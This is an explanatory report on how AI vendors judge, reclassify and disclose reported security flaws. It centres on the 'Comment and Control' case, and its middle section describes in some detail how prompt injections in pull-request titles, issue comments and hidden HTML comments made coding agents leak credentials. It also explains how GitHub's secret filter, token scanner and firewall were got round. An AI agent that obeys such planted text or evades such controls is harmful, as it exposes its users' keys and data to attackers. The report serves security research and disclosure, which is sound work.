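# How AI vendors reclassify reported security flaws, and what they should disclose

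## How a reported flaw is received, judged and recorded

Outsiders find many of the security flaws in commercial software. In a practice called coordinated disclosure, they customarily report a flaw privately to the company that makes the product (the vendor), give it time to act, and then publish. Participating vendors publish their rules for reporting flaws in a vulnerability disclosure policy, and some also run a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for valid reports.

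A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a security property a product is supposed to have, for instance that one customer can't read another's files. The vendor usually decides what those properties are. Reclassification is a vendor's decision to treat a reported flaw as less serious than, or different from, what the reporter described. It can be correct, because many reports are wrong and many describe a product working as designed. Reports about AI products are harder to judge because the products take instructions in ordinary language and vendors often haven't specified which instructions the products should refuse.

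### The bargain behind private reporting

In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the security technologist Bruce Schneier recounts how vendors once ignored researchers who reported flaws privately, and sometimes threatened to sue them. When researchers then announced flaws without the details, vendors called the flaws "theoretical". Vendors fixed the flaws only once researchers published everything, a practice called full disclosure. Schneier argues that because a flaw hurts users far more than it hurts the vendor, the vendor treats it as a public relations problem and spends money on it only when the publicity gets bad enough. On this view, private reporting works only as long as publication remains a credible threat.

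Microsoft made the vendors' case in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), which replaced the more loaded term "responsible disclosure" and described the arrangement most of the industry now recognises. The finder tells the vendor, or a go-between, and gives the vendor time to prepare a tested update before the details are published. Attacks already under way justify earlier publication. Microsoft's reason was that, in its experience over ten years, the chance of exploitation rises significantly once details are public. Katie Moussouris added in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that even a 1% failure rate in testing an update could affect millions of customers, and that checking that a fix breaks nothing else often takes longer than checking that it works.

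In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who led the security team for the Go programming language, describes vulnerability reporting as an exchange. The researcher supplies insight and confidentiality, and the maintainer owes a prompt response and credit. Valsorda thinks this exchange has lost its basis because language models now find flaws about as well as almost any researcher, attackers and maintainers can both run them, and the scarce work is sorting real flaws from false ones. If that's right, a vendor owes less for a private report than it used to. It also has weaker grounds for asking the researcher to stay silent, since secrecy protects users less when attackers can find the same flaw themselves.

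### What reports about AI products describe

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to do things such as run commands or read and write files. The model receives a task and a list of tools, and writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the task is done. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop often has the same access as the programmer, so a bad step can delete work or leak passwords. Vendors therefore add controls, such as a box asking the user to approve each command, and many reports concern ways around these controls.

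A prompt injection is text from an outsider that an AI system reads as data but follows as an instruction. It works because a language model takes in the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside content, such as a web page, as one run of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it, such as in an email or a comment in shared code, can try to steer the agent. The victim is typically a user who asked for something harmless. The harm depends on what the agent can reach. If an injection only alters a summary, it is a nuisance, but if the agent has access to a mailbox, it can send the contents to a stranger.

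A jailbreak is a prompt that a user, acting as the attacker, uses to get a model to produce what its maker has tried to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak doesn't have to put anyone's account or files at risk, so vendors often handle jailbreaks separately from security flaws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, excludes jailbreaks from the bounty rules it published in May 2026 and gives a separate address for reporting them.

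Either kind of attack can succeed one time and fail the next. Conventional software follows instructions that programmers wrote, whereas AI systems, as Piao, Li and Woods (2025) note in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, run on probabilistic rules learned from data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. One different word early on can change the rest of the reply. The result may also change because the earlier conversation is different or the vendor has replaced the model since the report came in.

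A few failed attempts to reproduce an attack are weak evidence that an AI flaw isn't real. If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If an attack works 5% of the time, a reviewer who tries it three times will see only failures in about 86% of cases, while an attacker who tries it a hundred times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

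### The path of a report

A report starts as a web form or an email. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it should include at least the type and severity of the flaw, its location, the steps to reproduce it and proof such as a script or screen recording. Many vendors take reports through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, companies that host reporting programmes and can also do the first review, known as triage. The reporter sees the status "New" and soon receives an acknowledgement. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies, recommends a set time for acknowledging reports, such as two to three business days.

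A reviewer then tries to reproduce the flaw. If HackerOne's own staff reproduce it, the report moves to "Pending Program Review", where the vendor can still change the outcome and the severity, according to HackerOne's *Report States*. In its *HackerOne Process*, the software company GitLab tells its engineers to "trust but verify" the platform's validation. A reviewer who can't reproduce the flaw, or can't see its impact, asks the reporter for more information. A HackerOne report that stays in "Needs More Info" for over 30 days closes automatically as informative, which could easily happen to a report of an intermittent AI flaw.

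The next consideration is scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw that a programme accepts. The vendor both writes and interprets the scope, which rests on a threat model, a statement of which attackers and actions the product is meant to withstand and what it leaves to the user. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* define a vulnerability as a bug that lets an attacker act "in violation of an expressed security policy", and the vendor sets that policy. A vendor that never promised a protection can therefore answer that no policy was violated. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has brokered disclosures between finders and vendors since 1988, has seen makers of internet-connected devices adopt threat models that badly underestimated hostile conditions. It expects similarly optimistic threat models in AI, according to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability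 Disclosure* (2017, now a regularly revised web edition).

When a vendor accepts a report as valid, it rates the flaw's severity. Vendors usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns judgements about how hard an attack is and how much damage it does into a score from 0 to 10. Bugcrowd instead sorts flaws into five priorities, from P1 (critical) down to P5. CISA and its partners warn vendors against assessing risk on the assumption that customers have followed the recommended precautions.

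The vendor also checks whether it already has the flaw on record. The reporter usually can't see those records, so they must largely trust the vendor's answer. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* requires a vendor to identify the earlier submission, or to give Bugcrowd evidence if it tracked the problem elsewhere. HackerOne only encourages vendors to give such details.

The vendor's engineers then write a fix and ideally let the reporter test it. For a hosted service, the vendor changes its own servers, and most customers get the fix at once. For software on customers' machines, there is often a delay, according to CERT/CC, because each customer has to install the update. The vendor may pay the reporter before the flaw is fixed. According to Bugcrowd's *Earning Cash Rewards*, payment on its platform is due when the vendor accepts the report as valid, while HackerOne lets the vendor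 decide whether to pay and how much.

The flaw may then receive a CVE identifier and a security advisory, both of them public. A CVE identifier refers to a single vulnerability in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, so that people discussing the flaw know they mean the same one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these identifiers, each within a set scope, and the CNA for a product is often its own vendor. A security advisory is the vendor's notice to customers. CISA and its partners want it to cover the affected versions, the severity, the remedy and any known exploitation, and to credit the finder. Finally, the reporter may publish an account of the flaw if the programme's terms allow it.

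### What the closing statuses do

The status a report is closed with affects the reporter's income and standing. HackerOne keeps a reputation score that starts at 100. Bugcrowd awards points and calculates accuracy, the share of a researcher's counted reports that were valid. The table combines the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation* and Bugcrowd's *How We Measure Researcher Performance* with the status definitions above.

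| Closing status | Payment | HackerOne reputation | Bugcrowd standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved: the vendor has fixed a valid flaw | Bounty, if the programme pays | +7, and 10 to 50 more with a bounty | 40 points for P1, down to 5 for P4; counts as valid |
| Informative (Bugcrowd: Informational): noted, no fix to come | Normally none | No change | Counts as valid for accuracy |
| Not Applicable: no demonstrated flaw, or no bearing on the product | None | −5 | No effect on accuracy |
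| Duplicate: the vendor already knew | Normally none; the first reporter collects | +2 if the vendor later resolves the original; −5 if the original was Not Applicable | 10 points for P1 and 5 for P2, once the vendor accepts the original |
| Out of Scope or Not Reproducible (separate statuses on Bugcrowd only) | None | Not used | Counts as invalid |

The status "Informative" is ambiguous. HackerOne defines it as meaning that a report contains valid information but requires no action, and adds that vendors often use it to imply accepted risk. It can therefore mean either that the report was irrelevant or that the flaw is real and the vendor has decided to accept it. Bugcrowd's instructions to vendors list its counterpart, Informational, among the accepted reports, but Bugcrowd's *Understanding Substates*, written for researchers, puts it under "rejected" while still marking it valid.

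A researcher can lose points even when a report is closed with "no change" to their reputation, because HackerOne grants 7 points as soon as the report reaches "Triaged" and takes them back if the vendor closes it as anything but resolved. A low reputation limits how many reports a researcher can file, and a high one brings invitations to private programmes. Some projects also require a minimum "Signal", HackerOne's score for the average quality of a person's reports. The widely used open-source project Node.js set out this requirement in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Since 19 February 2026, newcomers without a Signal have had to contact the project by another route.

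A report's status also affects whether it can be published. Under HackerOne's default setting, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days of a request if neither side objects. A report closed in any other way becomes public only if both sides agree. A vendor can also choose a setting that forbids publication whatever the status. If a reporter's formal request goes unanswered for 180 days despite monthly reminders, the reporter may publish as a last resort, unless the programme's policy rules it out. Under its *Standard Disclosure Terms*, Bugcrowd also applies its disclosure policies to duplicate, out-of-scope and not-applicable reports.

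A vendor can rule that a report describes nothing that needs fixing, yet still stop the reporter from publishing it. The defence is that attackers might be able to exploit a risk the vendor has accepted, but customers would also want to know about such a risk.

### Why the vendor decides

The vendor has the source code and the logs, pays the bounties, and is the only party that can change the product. It also has to read every report. In 2026 HackerOne reported that submissions had grown 76% in a year, reaching a record in March, and that about 25% of findings proved exploitable. If vendors had to accept reporters' own descriptions, the system would be overwhelmed by findings that did not prove exploitable.

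Even so, the vendor is not a neutral judge. Schneier's point about incentives applies to the ruling as well as the repair, because calling a flaw minor saves the vendor money and embarrassment while most of the risk stays with users. The platforms offer only a limited check, and vendors are their customers. On Bugcrowd, the vendor decides the final status, and a reporter who has tried and failed to settle a disagreement can open a support ticket. HackerOne's *Platform Standards* sets common rules for judging reports, but vendors can opt out, and any exceptions they document take precedence. Anthropic's policy gives the company "sole discretion" to decide whether a vulnerability exists. A reporter can take a case to an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA, which can press for an answer and help with publication, but the vendor still controls the fix.

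### The forms reclassification takes

The simplest way for a vendor to reclassify a report is to decline it, closing it as informative, not applicable or out of scope. The vendor may instead accept the flaw but give it a lower severity score, usually with a smaller payment. Or it may merge the report into another, saying that both have the same underlying cause. Merging is sound engineering when one fix resolves both reports, but otherwise it harms the second reporter and may leave the public record incomplete.

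In the remaining forms, the vendor makes a real change. In a silent fix, it repairs the flaw without a CVE, an advisory or a clear mention in the release notes. CISA and its partners advise against this because customers are far less likely to install an update when they don't know it fixes a security flaw. Customers of a hosted service have nothing to install, but a silent fix doesn't prompt them to check whether anyone attacked them before the repair.

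A vendor may also leave the product unchanged and revise the documentation, so that the reported behaviour becomes a stated risk or the user's responsibility. Anthropic says it may, at its discretion, pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk. The new wording is public, but customers can't tell that a report prompted it unless the vendor adds a note.

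## One attack reported to Anthropic, Google and GitHub

In November 2025 Anthropic paid the security researcher Aonan Guan $100 for reporting a flaw that it rated 9.4 out of 10, and added a warning to the affected product's documentation. Google and GitHub later received reports of much the same attack on their own products. Guan published all three cases on 15 April 2026 with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, calling the attack "Comment and Control". The name is a pun on "command and control", the channel through which an attacker directs machines they have taken over, which in these attacks was GitHub.

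### How a stranger's text reached the agents

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where programmers keep shared code. On a public project, almost anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request), propose a code change (a pull request), or comment on either. A service called GitHub Actions runs automated jobs in response. The project's maintainers describe each job in a file called a workflow, and GitHub runs it on a temporary machine called a runner. Maintainers increasingly give these jobs to AI agents, which review pull requests, sort issues and repair failing tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each supply a ready-made agent for such jobs, according to *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in these systems.

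An agent of this kind needs a key to use the vendor's model and a token to post comments or change code on GitHub. Maintainers store these credentials as "secrets", and the workflow passes them to the runner, usually as environment variables, which are named values that programs on the machine can read. The workflow also copies text from issues and pull requests into the model's prompt, including text from people the project has no reason to trust (Microsoft, 2026). The runner therefore holds both the project's credentials and text from strangers, and the model can run commands on that machine.

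Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. According to Guan's *Comment and Control* (2026), it pasted the pull request's title into the prompt, set no limit on the tools Claude could use, and passed along all the runner's environment variables. Guan opened a pull request whose title contained instructions. Claude carried them out and reported the output as a "security finding", which the software posted as a comment on the pull request. An attacker could read the stolen keys in that comment. The keys also appeared in the job's log, where few people look. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, The Register, 2026) reports that an attacker could then change the title back to something innocuous, close the pull request and delete the comment.

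Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to GitHub issues, and its prompt included each issue's title, body and comments. The researchers posted a comment that looked like another section of the prompt and described its contents as trusted. Gemini followed the comment instead of Google's safety instructions and posted its own API key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent starts work when someone assigns it an issue, and it delivers the result as a pull request. Here the researchers hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't show on the page but the agent still receives. A maintainer would see only a harmless request and assign it to Copilot.

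GitHub had also built three protections into the environment Copilot runs in, and Guan got past all of them. A filter removed sensitive variables from the commands that Copilot ran, but a command could still read them from other programs on the machine, which kept their own copies. A scanner searched Copilot's changes for anything that looked like a GitHub token, but it didn't recognise encoded tokens. A firewall restricted outgoing connections to an approved list, but the list had to include GitHub, so Copilot could deliver the tokens to the attacker in an ordinary pull request. The demonstration exposed four credentials.

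### Who was exposed

Guan demonstrated the attack on Claude in a test repository. None of the published accounts reports a theft from a real project or estimates how many projects were vulnerable.

A project's exposure to the attack depended heavily on how its maintainers had configured the agent. Outsiders usually can't write to a project directly, so they change their own copy, called a fork, and propose the changes in a pull request. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork. Guan acknowledges this limit but adds that some projects remove it, for instance by using the pull_request_target trigger, which gives the workflow access to the project's secrets even when the change comes from a fork.

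It isn't clear how common that is. VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* (2026) reported that most AI agents on GitHub require this trigger. But the sample workflow in the product's README (its main documentation page), Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, uses the ordinary trigger. If a project copied the sample unchanged, a stranger's fork wouldn't have received the Anthropic key, so the review couldn't have run. The likely attackers there would be collaborators who could already write to the project. The attack on Claude was probably less open to outsiders than a score of 9.4 suggests.

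The rule about forks doesn't stop malicious text in an issue or a comment, because those belong to the project itself. The researchers used this route against Gemini. With Copilot, a person has to assign the issue first, but nobody reading the page normally could see what assigning it would trigger.

### What the three companies did

The table combines Guan's account, the dates Lyons reported, and details of the fixes from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

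| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date reported | October 2025 | After the attack on Claude | After the attack on Claude |
| First reply | Asked whether the attack could steal keys and tokens | Accepted the report | Closed it as informative: a "known issue" that staff were "unable to reproduce" |
| Severity | Critical, 9.3, then 9.4 | No published score | No published score; at first "not a significant security risk" in substance |
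| Payment | $100 (November 2025) | $1,337 | $500 (March 2026) |
| Fix | Blocked one command | Added protective instructions to the prompt | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
| Documentation change | Warning that the product is not hardened against prompt injection | None reported | None reported |
| CVE | None as of April 2026 | None as of April 2026 | None as of April 2026 |
| Public advisory | None as of April 2026 | None as of April 2026 | None as of April 2026 |

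Guan's first submission to Anthropic showed only that Claude would run a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether the same method could reach anything more sensitive. Guan showed that it could, and in November the company raised the score slightly. This part of the process worked well because the reviewers asked for evidence of harm instead of closing the report for lack of it.

Anthropic's fix blocked only one command, which lists running programs and which Guan had used to read the environment variables. Guan objects that other commands reveal the same information, and that a code reviewer should have a short list of permitted tools instead of a list of forbidden ones. He told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle with different instructions. He hadn't attempted a full bypass after the fix, but his inference is reasonable because Claude kept nearly all the access that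 had made the attack possible.

Anthropic's $100 payment was less than a tenth of Google's. VentureBeat links it to how Anthropic's bounty programme separates flaws in agent tools from flaws in model safety. Anthropic later published rules that set the same amount for a report that leads to new documentation.

Google paid $1,337 and credited five people: Guan, Liu, Neil Fendley, Senapati Diwangkara and Yinzhi Cao. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes the amount as undisclosed, so the figure comes only from Guan. Google fixed the flaw by adding "guardrail prompts", extra text that tells the model how to behave, and left the agent's tools unchanged. The attack had worked by overriding instructions of this kind. Adding more may make the attack harder, but it doesn't limit what Gemini can do if the attack succeeds.

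GitHub came closest to dismissing the report. Its staff answered that this was a known issue without significant security risk, and that they couldn't reproduce it. These answers could both be true, though they seem inconsistent. GitHub may well have known that programs on the runner could read each other's variables and still have failed to reproduce this attack, especially since it depended on a model's response.

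Guan had reverse-engineered the agent's code, and he replied by sending GitHub the filter and the list of variables it was supposed to remove, rather than relying on another demonstration. This was good evidence because HackerOne's definition of a vulnerability depends on an expressed security policy, and a company that writes a filter to keep tokens away from an agent's commands has fairly clearly expressed one. GitHub reopened the report.

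Even when GitHub closed the report as resolved, it changed its description of the problem less than that status suggests. In its closing message, GitHub called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation", offered the $500 as a thank-you, and said it was "actively exploring ways to further restrict this". VentureBeat reported that all three companies had patched their products, but that is hard to reconcile with GitHub's message.

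Guan would agree with GitHub that the problem is architectural. He argues that the injected text is "not a bug" in the ordinary sense, because an agent has to read strangers' text to do its job and often holds valuable keys while doing so. They disagree about how a vendor should respond. GitHub initially treated the fact that the flaw was already known as a reason to close the report, while Guan thinks vendors should warn users and cut back the agent's tools and credentials. Merritt Baer, chief security officer at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, similarly told VentureBeat that protection belongs "at the action boundary, not the model boundary".

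The three responses are an imperfect test of the companies' policies because the attacks differed. The one on Copilot needed a person's unwitting help and had to defeat more protections than the other two, so GitHub had some grounds for thinking it less serious. Still, all three companies paid for a demonstration that text from strangers could be used to extract credentials, and none had told the public by the time Guan's post appeared. None answered Lyons's questions either.

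Guan told Lyons that he knew some users had pinned their workflows to an older version, and that without an advisory they "may never know they are vulnerable". The concern applies to Anthropic's product. Although the sample workflow fetches the latest version each time, users who had pinned theirs to one version, a common precaution against malicious updates, did not receive the change automatically. Copilot Agent's users had nothing to install, but they too might have wanted to replace their keys. By August 2026 Anthropic had assigned a CVE to a comparable flaw in Claude Code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*.

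### When Anthropic first gave its warning

Anthropic's best defence is that it never offered the product for use on strangers' code. Anthropic states in the README's "Security Considerations" section that the action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that people should use it only on pull requests they trust. It also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve outside contributions before any workflow runs. If Anthropic published this warning before October 2025, Guan had reported a limitation that users already knew about; otherwise, users learned of it because of the report.

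Press accounts differ on where the warning came from. VentureBeat attributed it to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the safety report that Anthropic issued with that model, and said in its headline that the card had "predicted" the attack. But Anthropic published the card on 16 April 2026, according to AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. That was the day after Guan's post and about six months after his report. Anthropic had already scored the attack and paid for the report by then, so the card can't have predicted it.

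Lyons dates the warning to November 2025, when Anthropic "updated" the section in the README. Guan also describes the new documentation as part of Anthropic's response to him, and quotes the company as saying that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The November README is therefore the earliest dated publication of the warning, roughly a month after the report. "Updated" could mean that the section already had a shorter caution, but none of these accounts mentions one.

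The warning is reasonable despite its late date. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, which introduced the product on 6 August 2025, takes its examples from flaws the product caught in code by Anthropic's own engineers. A tool that finds colleagues' mistakes is useful even if it isn't safe to run on a stranger's code. The advice to require approval is also sensible for this attack, because the instructions were in a visible title where a maintainer could notice them. It would help less against instructions hidden the way Guan hid them from Copilot's users.

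The warning is harder to reconcile with the score. Anthropic could have closed the report as out of scope if the product wasn't meant to withstand hostile text from outsiders, but it rated the flaw critical. The company seems to have accepted that the harm was real while leaving users to do most of the work of preventing it. Anyone who installed the product between August and November did so without the warning, unless an earlier version of the warning existed. The README section has no date and doesn't mention a report, so returning users could not easily have told that the advice was new.

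## Which AI flaws vendors' written policies accept

A researcher who finds a flaw like the one Guan reported will usually first check whether the vendor's published policy accepts reports of that kind. Many AI vendors have no published policy, and most of the policies that do exist don't cover AI.

### What 264 vendors have put in writing

The broadest evidence comes from a study that Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh presented at USENIX Security 2026, a leading academic conference. They took companies from nine AI categories in the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and had 264 after removing duplicates. For each company, they searched the web, the reporting platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and a collection of security.txt files, where websites publish their security contacts. They then checked the company's own site.

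Piao and colleagues found no public way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty programme, 16% took reports without paying for them, and 21 companies offered only a contact address. Only 8% of the companies that provide generative models lacked a reporting channel, compared with 68% of those selling platforms for data science and machine learning. The researchers suggest that those platforms may be harder for outsiders to reach and attack.

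The researchers sorted the text of the 168 documents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. They used a keyword search and a manual reading to identify 48 companies, 18% of the sample, whose policies mentioned AI flaws. They divided what those companies had written into 422 short passages and labelled each by theme. To test the labels, two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, at 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance and has a maximum of 1. One researcher then labelled the rest.

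Piao and colleagues sort the 264 companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies tell researchers how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, invite such reports and explain what they will accept. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly just add AI products or types of flaw to an existing list. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing. The 115 "silent" companies have a policy or a contact address but haven't updated it for AI. The 103 "restrictive" companies refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel.

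"Restrictive" is a misleading label, because 96 of those 103 companies have no channel for reports of any kind. Only seven, including the travel site Tripadvisor, expressly refuse AI reports, and one of them, the bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary. The totals are also slightly inconsistent. The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53 with a position on AI, but only 48 companies' policies supposedly mention it.

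A company may accept AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has no mention of AI flaws in its policy, yet it has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. Another 49 companies whose policies don't mention AI flaws use a platform whose report form offers AI categories, so a researcher can file an AI flaw without knowing whether the company accepts it.

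### Acceptance by type of flaw

Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table lists the main types, with acceptance rates calculated from those counts.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
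| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The study's text gives two rates for harmful output, 42% and 45%, and two for hallucination, 14% and 17%. The counts match 45% and 14%. The 17% probably comes from dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions.

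Across all 140 mentions, whether a company accepts a flaw depends heavily on how its policy describes it. Companies accepted 29 of 32 flaws (91%) that they described as a breach of the system's security, such as one customer reading another's data. They accepted 40 of 58 (69%) described as an attack on the model, and 25 of 50 (50%) described by what the model produces or does for users. An attack can fit more than one description. For example, a prompt injection that leaks a customer's files is also a data access flaw, and no policy in the sample excluded data access flaws.

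Eight companies excluded flaws reported without evidence of harm. Asana, for example, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model. Five said the results weren't consistently reproducible, four accepted the risk as low, and two, including OpenAI, said there was no direct fix. The demand for evidence of harm is the easiest of these reasons to defend, because a reporter can meet it. The lack of a fix explains why a company won't pay a bounty, but it doesn't make users any safer.

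Reluctance to pay doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for conventional ones. The other 13 set separate rewards, and nine of those paid more than they did for most conventional flaws of similar severity, while four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional one.

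### How the policies have changed

Piao and colleagues used archived web pages and the platforms' change logs to trace 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 companies between 2018 and 2025. About 38% of the changes concerned what a company accepted, and 19% concerned what it excluded. The earliest was an exclusion that Tripadvisor added in December 2018. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in 2025 up to August.

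The study dates Asana's acceptance of prompt injection reports to March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another. Both dates look doubtful because the term came into use only in 2022.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these vendors, taken from the AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the database relies on press reports and public submissions, which pick up offensive chatbot replies more readily than security flaws that a vendor has quietly fixed. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through dedicated channels and share the data with outside researchers, though they don't argue that bounty programmes should cover these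 problems.

The study is also limited to what companies have written, and a company may accept more or less than its policy suggests. The researchers couldn't see the scope of private programmes, and Gartner's lists favour established products. The acceptance rates are based on so few companies that the rate for prompt injection would move by about seven percentage points if one company reversed its position.

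### Where five large companies draw the line

The largest vendors have kept revising their rules since the study's data ended in August 2025. The table summarises which flaws OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, GitHub and Anthropic treat as security problems and which they treat as problems with a model's behaviour.

| Company | What it accepts | What it leaves out | Where model safety reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
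| OpenAI | Outsiders' text that hijacks a user's agent and does harm, at least half the time | Jailbreaks, except in invited campaigns | A safety bounty for listed risks; a feedback form for other model behaviour (2024 rules) |
| Google | Injections that change a victim's account or leak their data | Jailbreaks and false statements in the user's own session | The feedback button in the product |
| Microsoft | Injections with a security impact on someone other than the attacker | Injections that affect only the attacker; leaks of the model's standing instructions | The same portal, marked "AI derived harm" |
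| GitHub | An agent that reaches outside its assigned repository, or whose changes skip required review | Prompt injection in itself | A separate channel without rewards |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | A dedicated email address |

OpenAI's policy has changed the most. A 2024 version of its security bounty rules excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had a "directly verifiable security impact". OpenAI explained that model safety issues often need substantial research and aren't separate bugs with direct fixes. It directed reports of these issues to a feedback form and paid nothing for them. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts risks even if they don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme covers third-party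 text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak information or take a harmful action. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes.

OpenAI requires the reported behaviour to occur at least 50% of the time. This spares reviewers from investigating results they can't confirm, but it's a poor measure of danger, because an attacker can repeat an unreliable injection or send it to more people. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that there must also be a clear set of steps to address the problem. OpenAI told researchers that it can't reward "requests for general product improvements". A researcher who showed that an agent's whole design was unsafe might therefore have more trouble qualifying than one who found a small, fixable gap.

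OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme but doesn't treat them all as trivial. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applicants to look for a single prompt that would defeat ChatGPT Agent's protections on ten biological and chemical safety questions. A second contest, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), offered $25,000 for the first prompt to do the same to GPT-5, more than the $20,000 maximum in the 2024 security bounty rules. A single prompt that defeats a whole set of protections is specific enough to test and reward, but OpenAI learns very little from a rude chatbot reply that a user has deliberately prompted.

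Whether Google accepts a reported AI flaw depends mainly on who is affected. Google (2023) accepted injections that are invisible to victims and change their accounts or belongings, but excluded jailbreaks and false answers in a user's own session. In October 2025 the company moved AI issues from its older abuse programme into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that people should report unsafe content with the product's feedback button because it records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This justifies a separate channel better than simply stating that content isn't a security matter.

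Google's new AI bug bounty programme most likely excludes only prompt injections that have no clear security impact. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the exclusion too broadly, saying that prompt injections are out of scope. Another news report, *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, lists two injections among Google's own examples of qualifying bugs. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes the most serious category as attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". It also reports that Google's staff had conceded that the earlier scope "wasn't always clear".

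The quotation in the title of Piao and colleagues' study also comes from Google, and the study makes it sound more dismissive than it was. It cites "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" as a typical reason for putting content safety out of scope. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google uses the sentence to explain that it has a separate programme for these risks because they call for protections against large-scale misuse instead of a single repair. The same rules accept reports of any abuse risk in the services that Google's main programme covers.

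Microsoft lists prompt injection as a type of vulnerability and rates its severity by the result, such as the theft of another user's data. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* doesn't normally pay for injections that affect only the attacker, or for attacks that reveal the system prompt, the standing instructions a vendor gives its model. Microsoft refers researchers who find flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Reports of harmful content go through the same portal as security reports, under the label "AI derived harm". Microsoft decides whether to investigate them but doesn't give them a severity rating. Because the portal is shared, a researcher who misjudges the category still sends the report to the right place.

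GitHub's rules are narrower than those of its parent company, Microsoft. GitHub lists prompt injection among the ineligible submissions for Copilot, including instructions hidden in issues, comments and files. It wants reports to show an agent reaching outside its assigned repository, or its changes being merged without the required review. In *Raising the bar*, a 2026 blog post, GitHub also asks for reports of ways around "an actual security control" that don't depend on users actively trusting malicious content.

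Guan's attack on Copilot shows how hard these tests are to apply. The instructions were in an issue, which counts against the report, but the attack bypassed GitHub's own protections, which counts in its favour. It's also debatable whether the maintainer who assigned the issue could "actively trust" text that the page didn't display. Reports of flaws in the Copilot Chat extension for the editor Visual Studio Code go to Microsoft instead, so a similar injection there could be judged by a different rule.

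Under its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic accepts flaws in its infrastructure and code but excludes issues with "model content and responses". The rules do not mention prompt injection. An injection against an agent usually involves both the model and the surrounding code, because the model follows a stranger's text and the code then lets it act. Someone reporting an injection would do well to explain what the code should have prevented.

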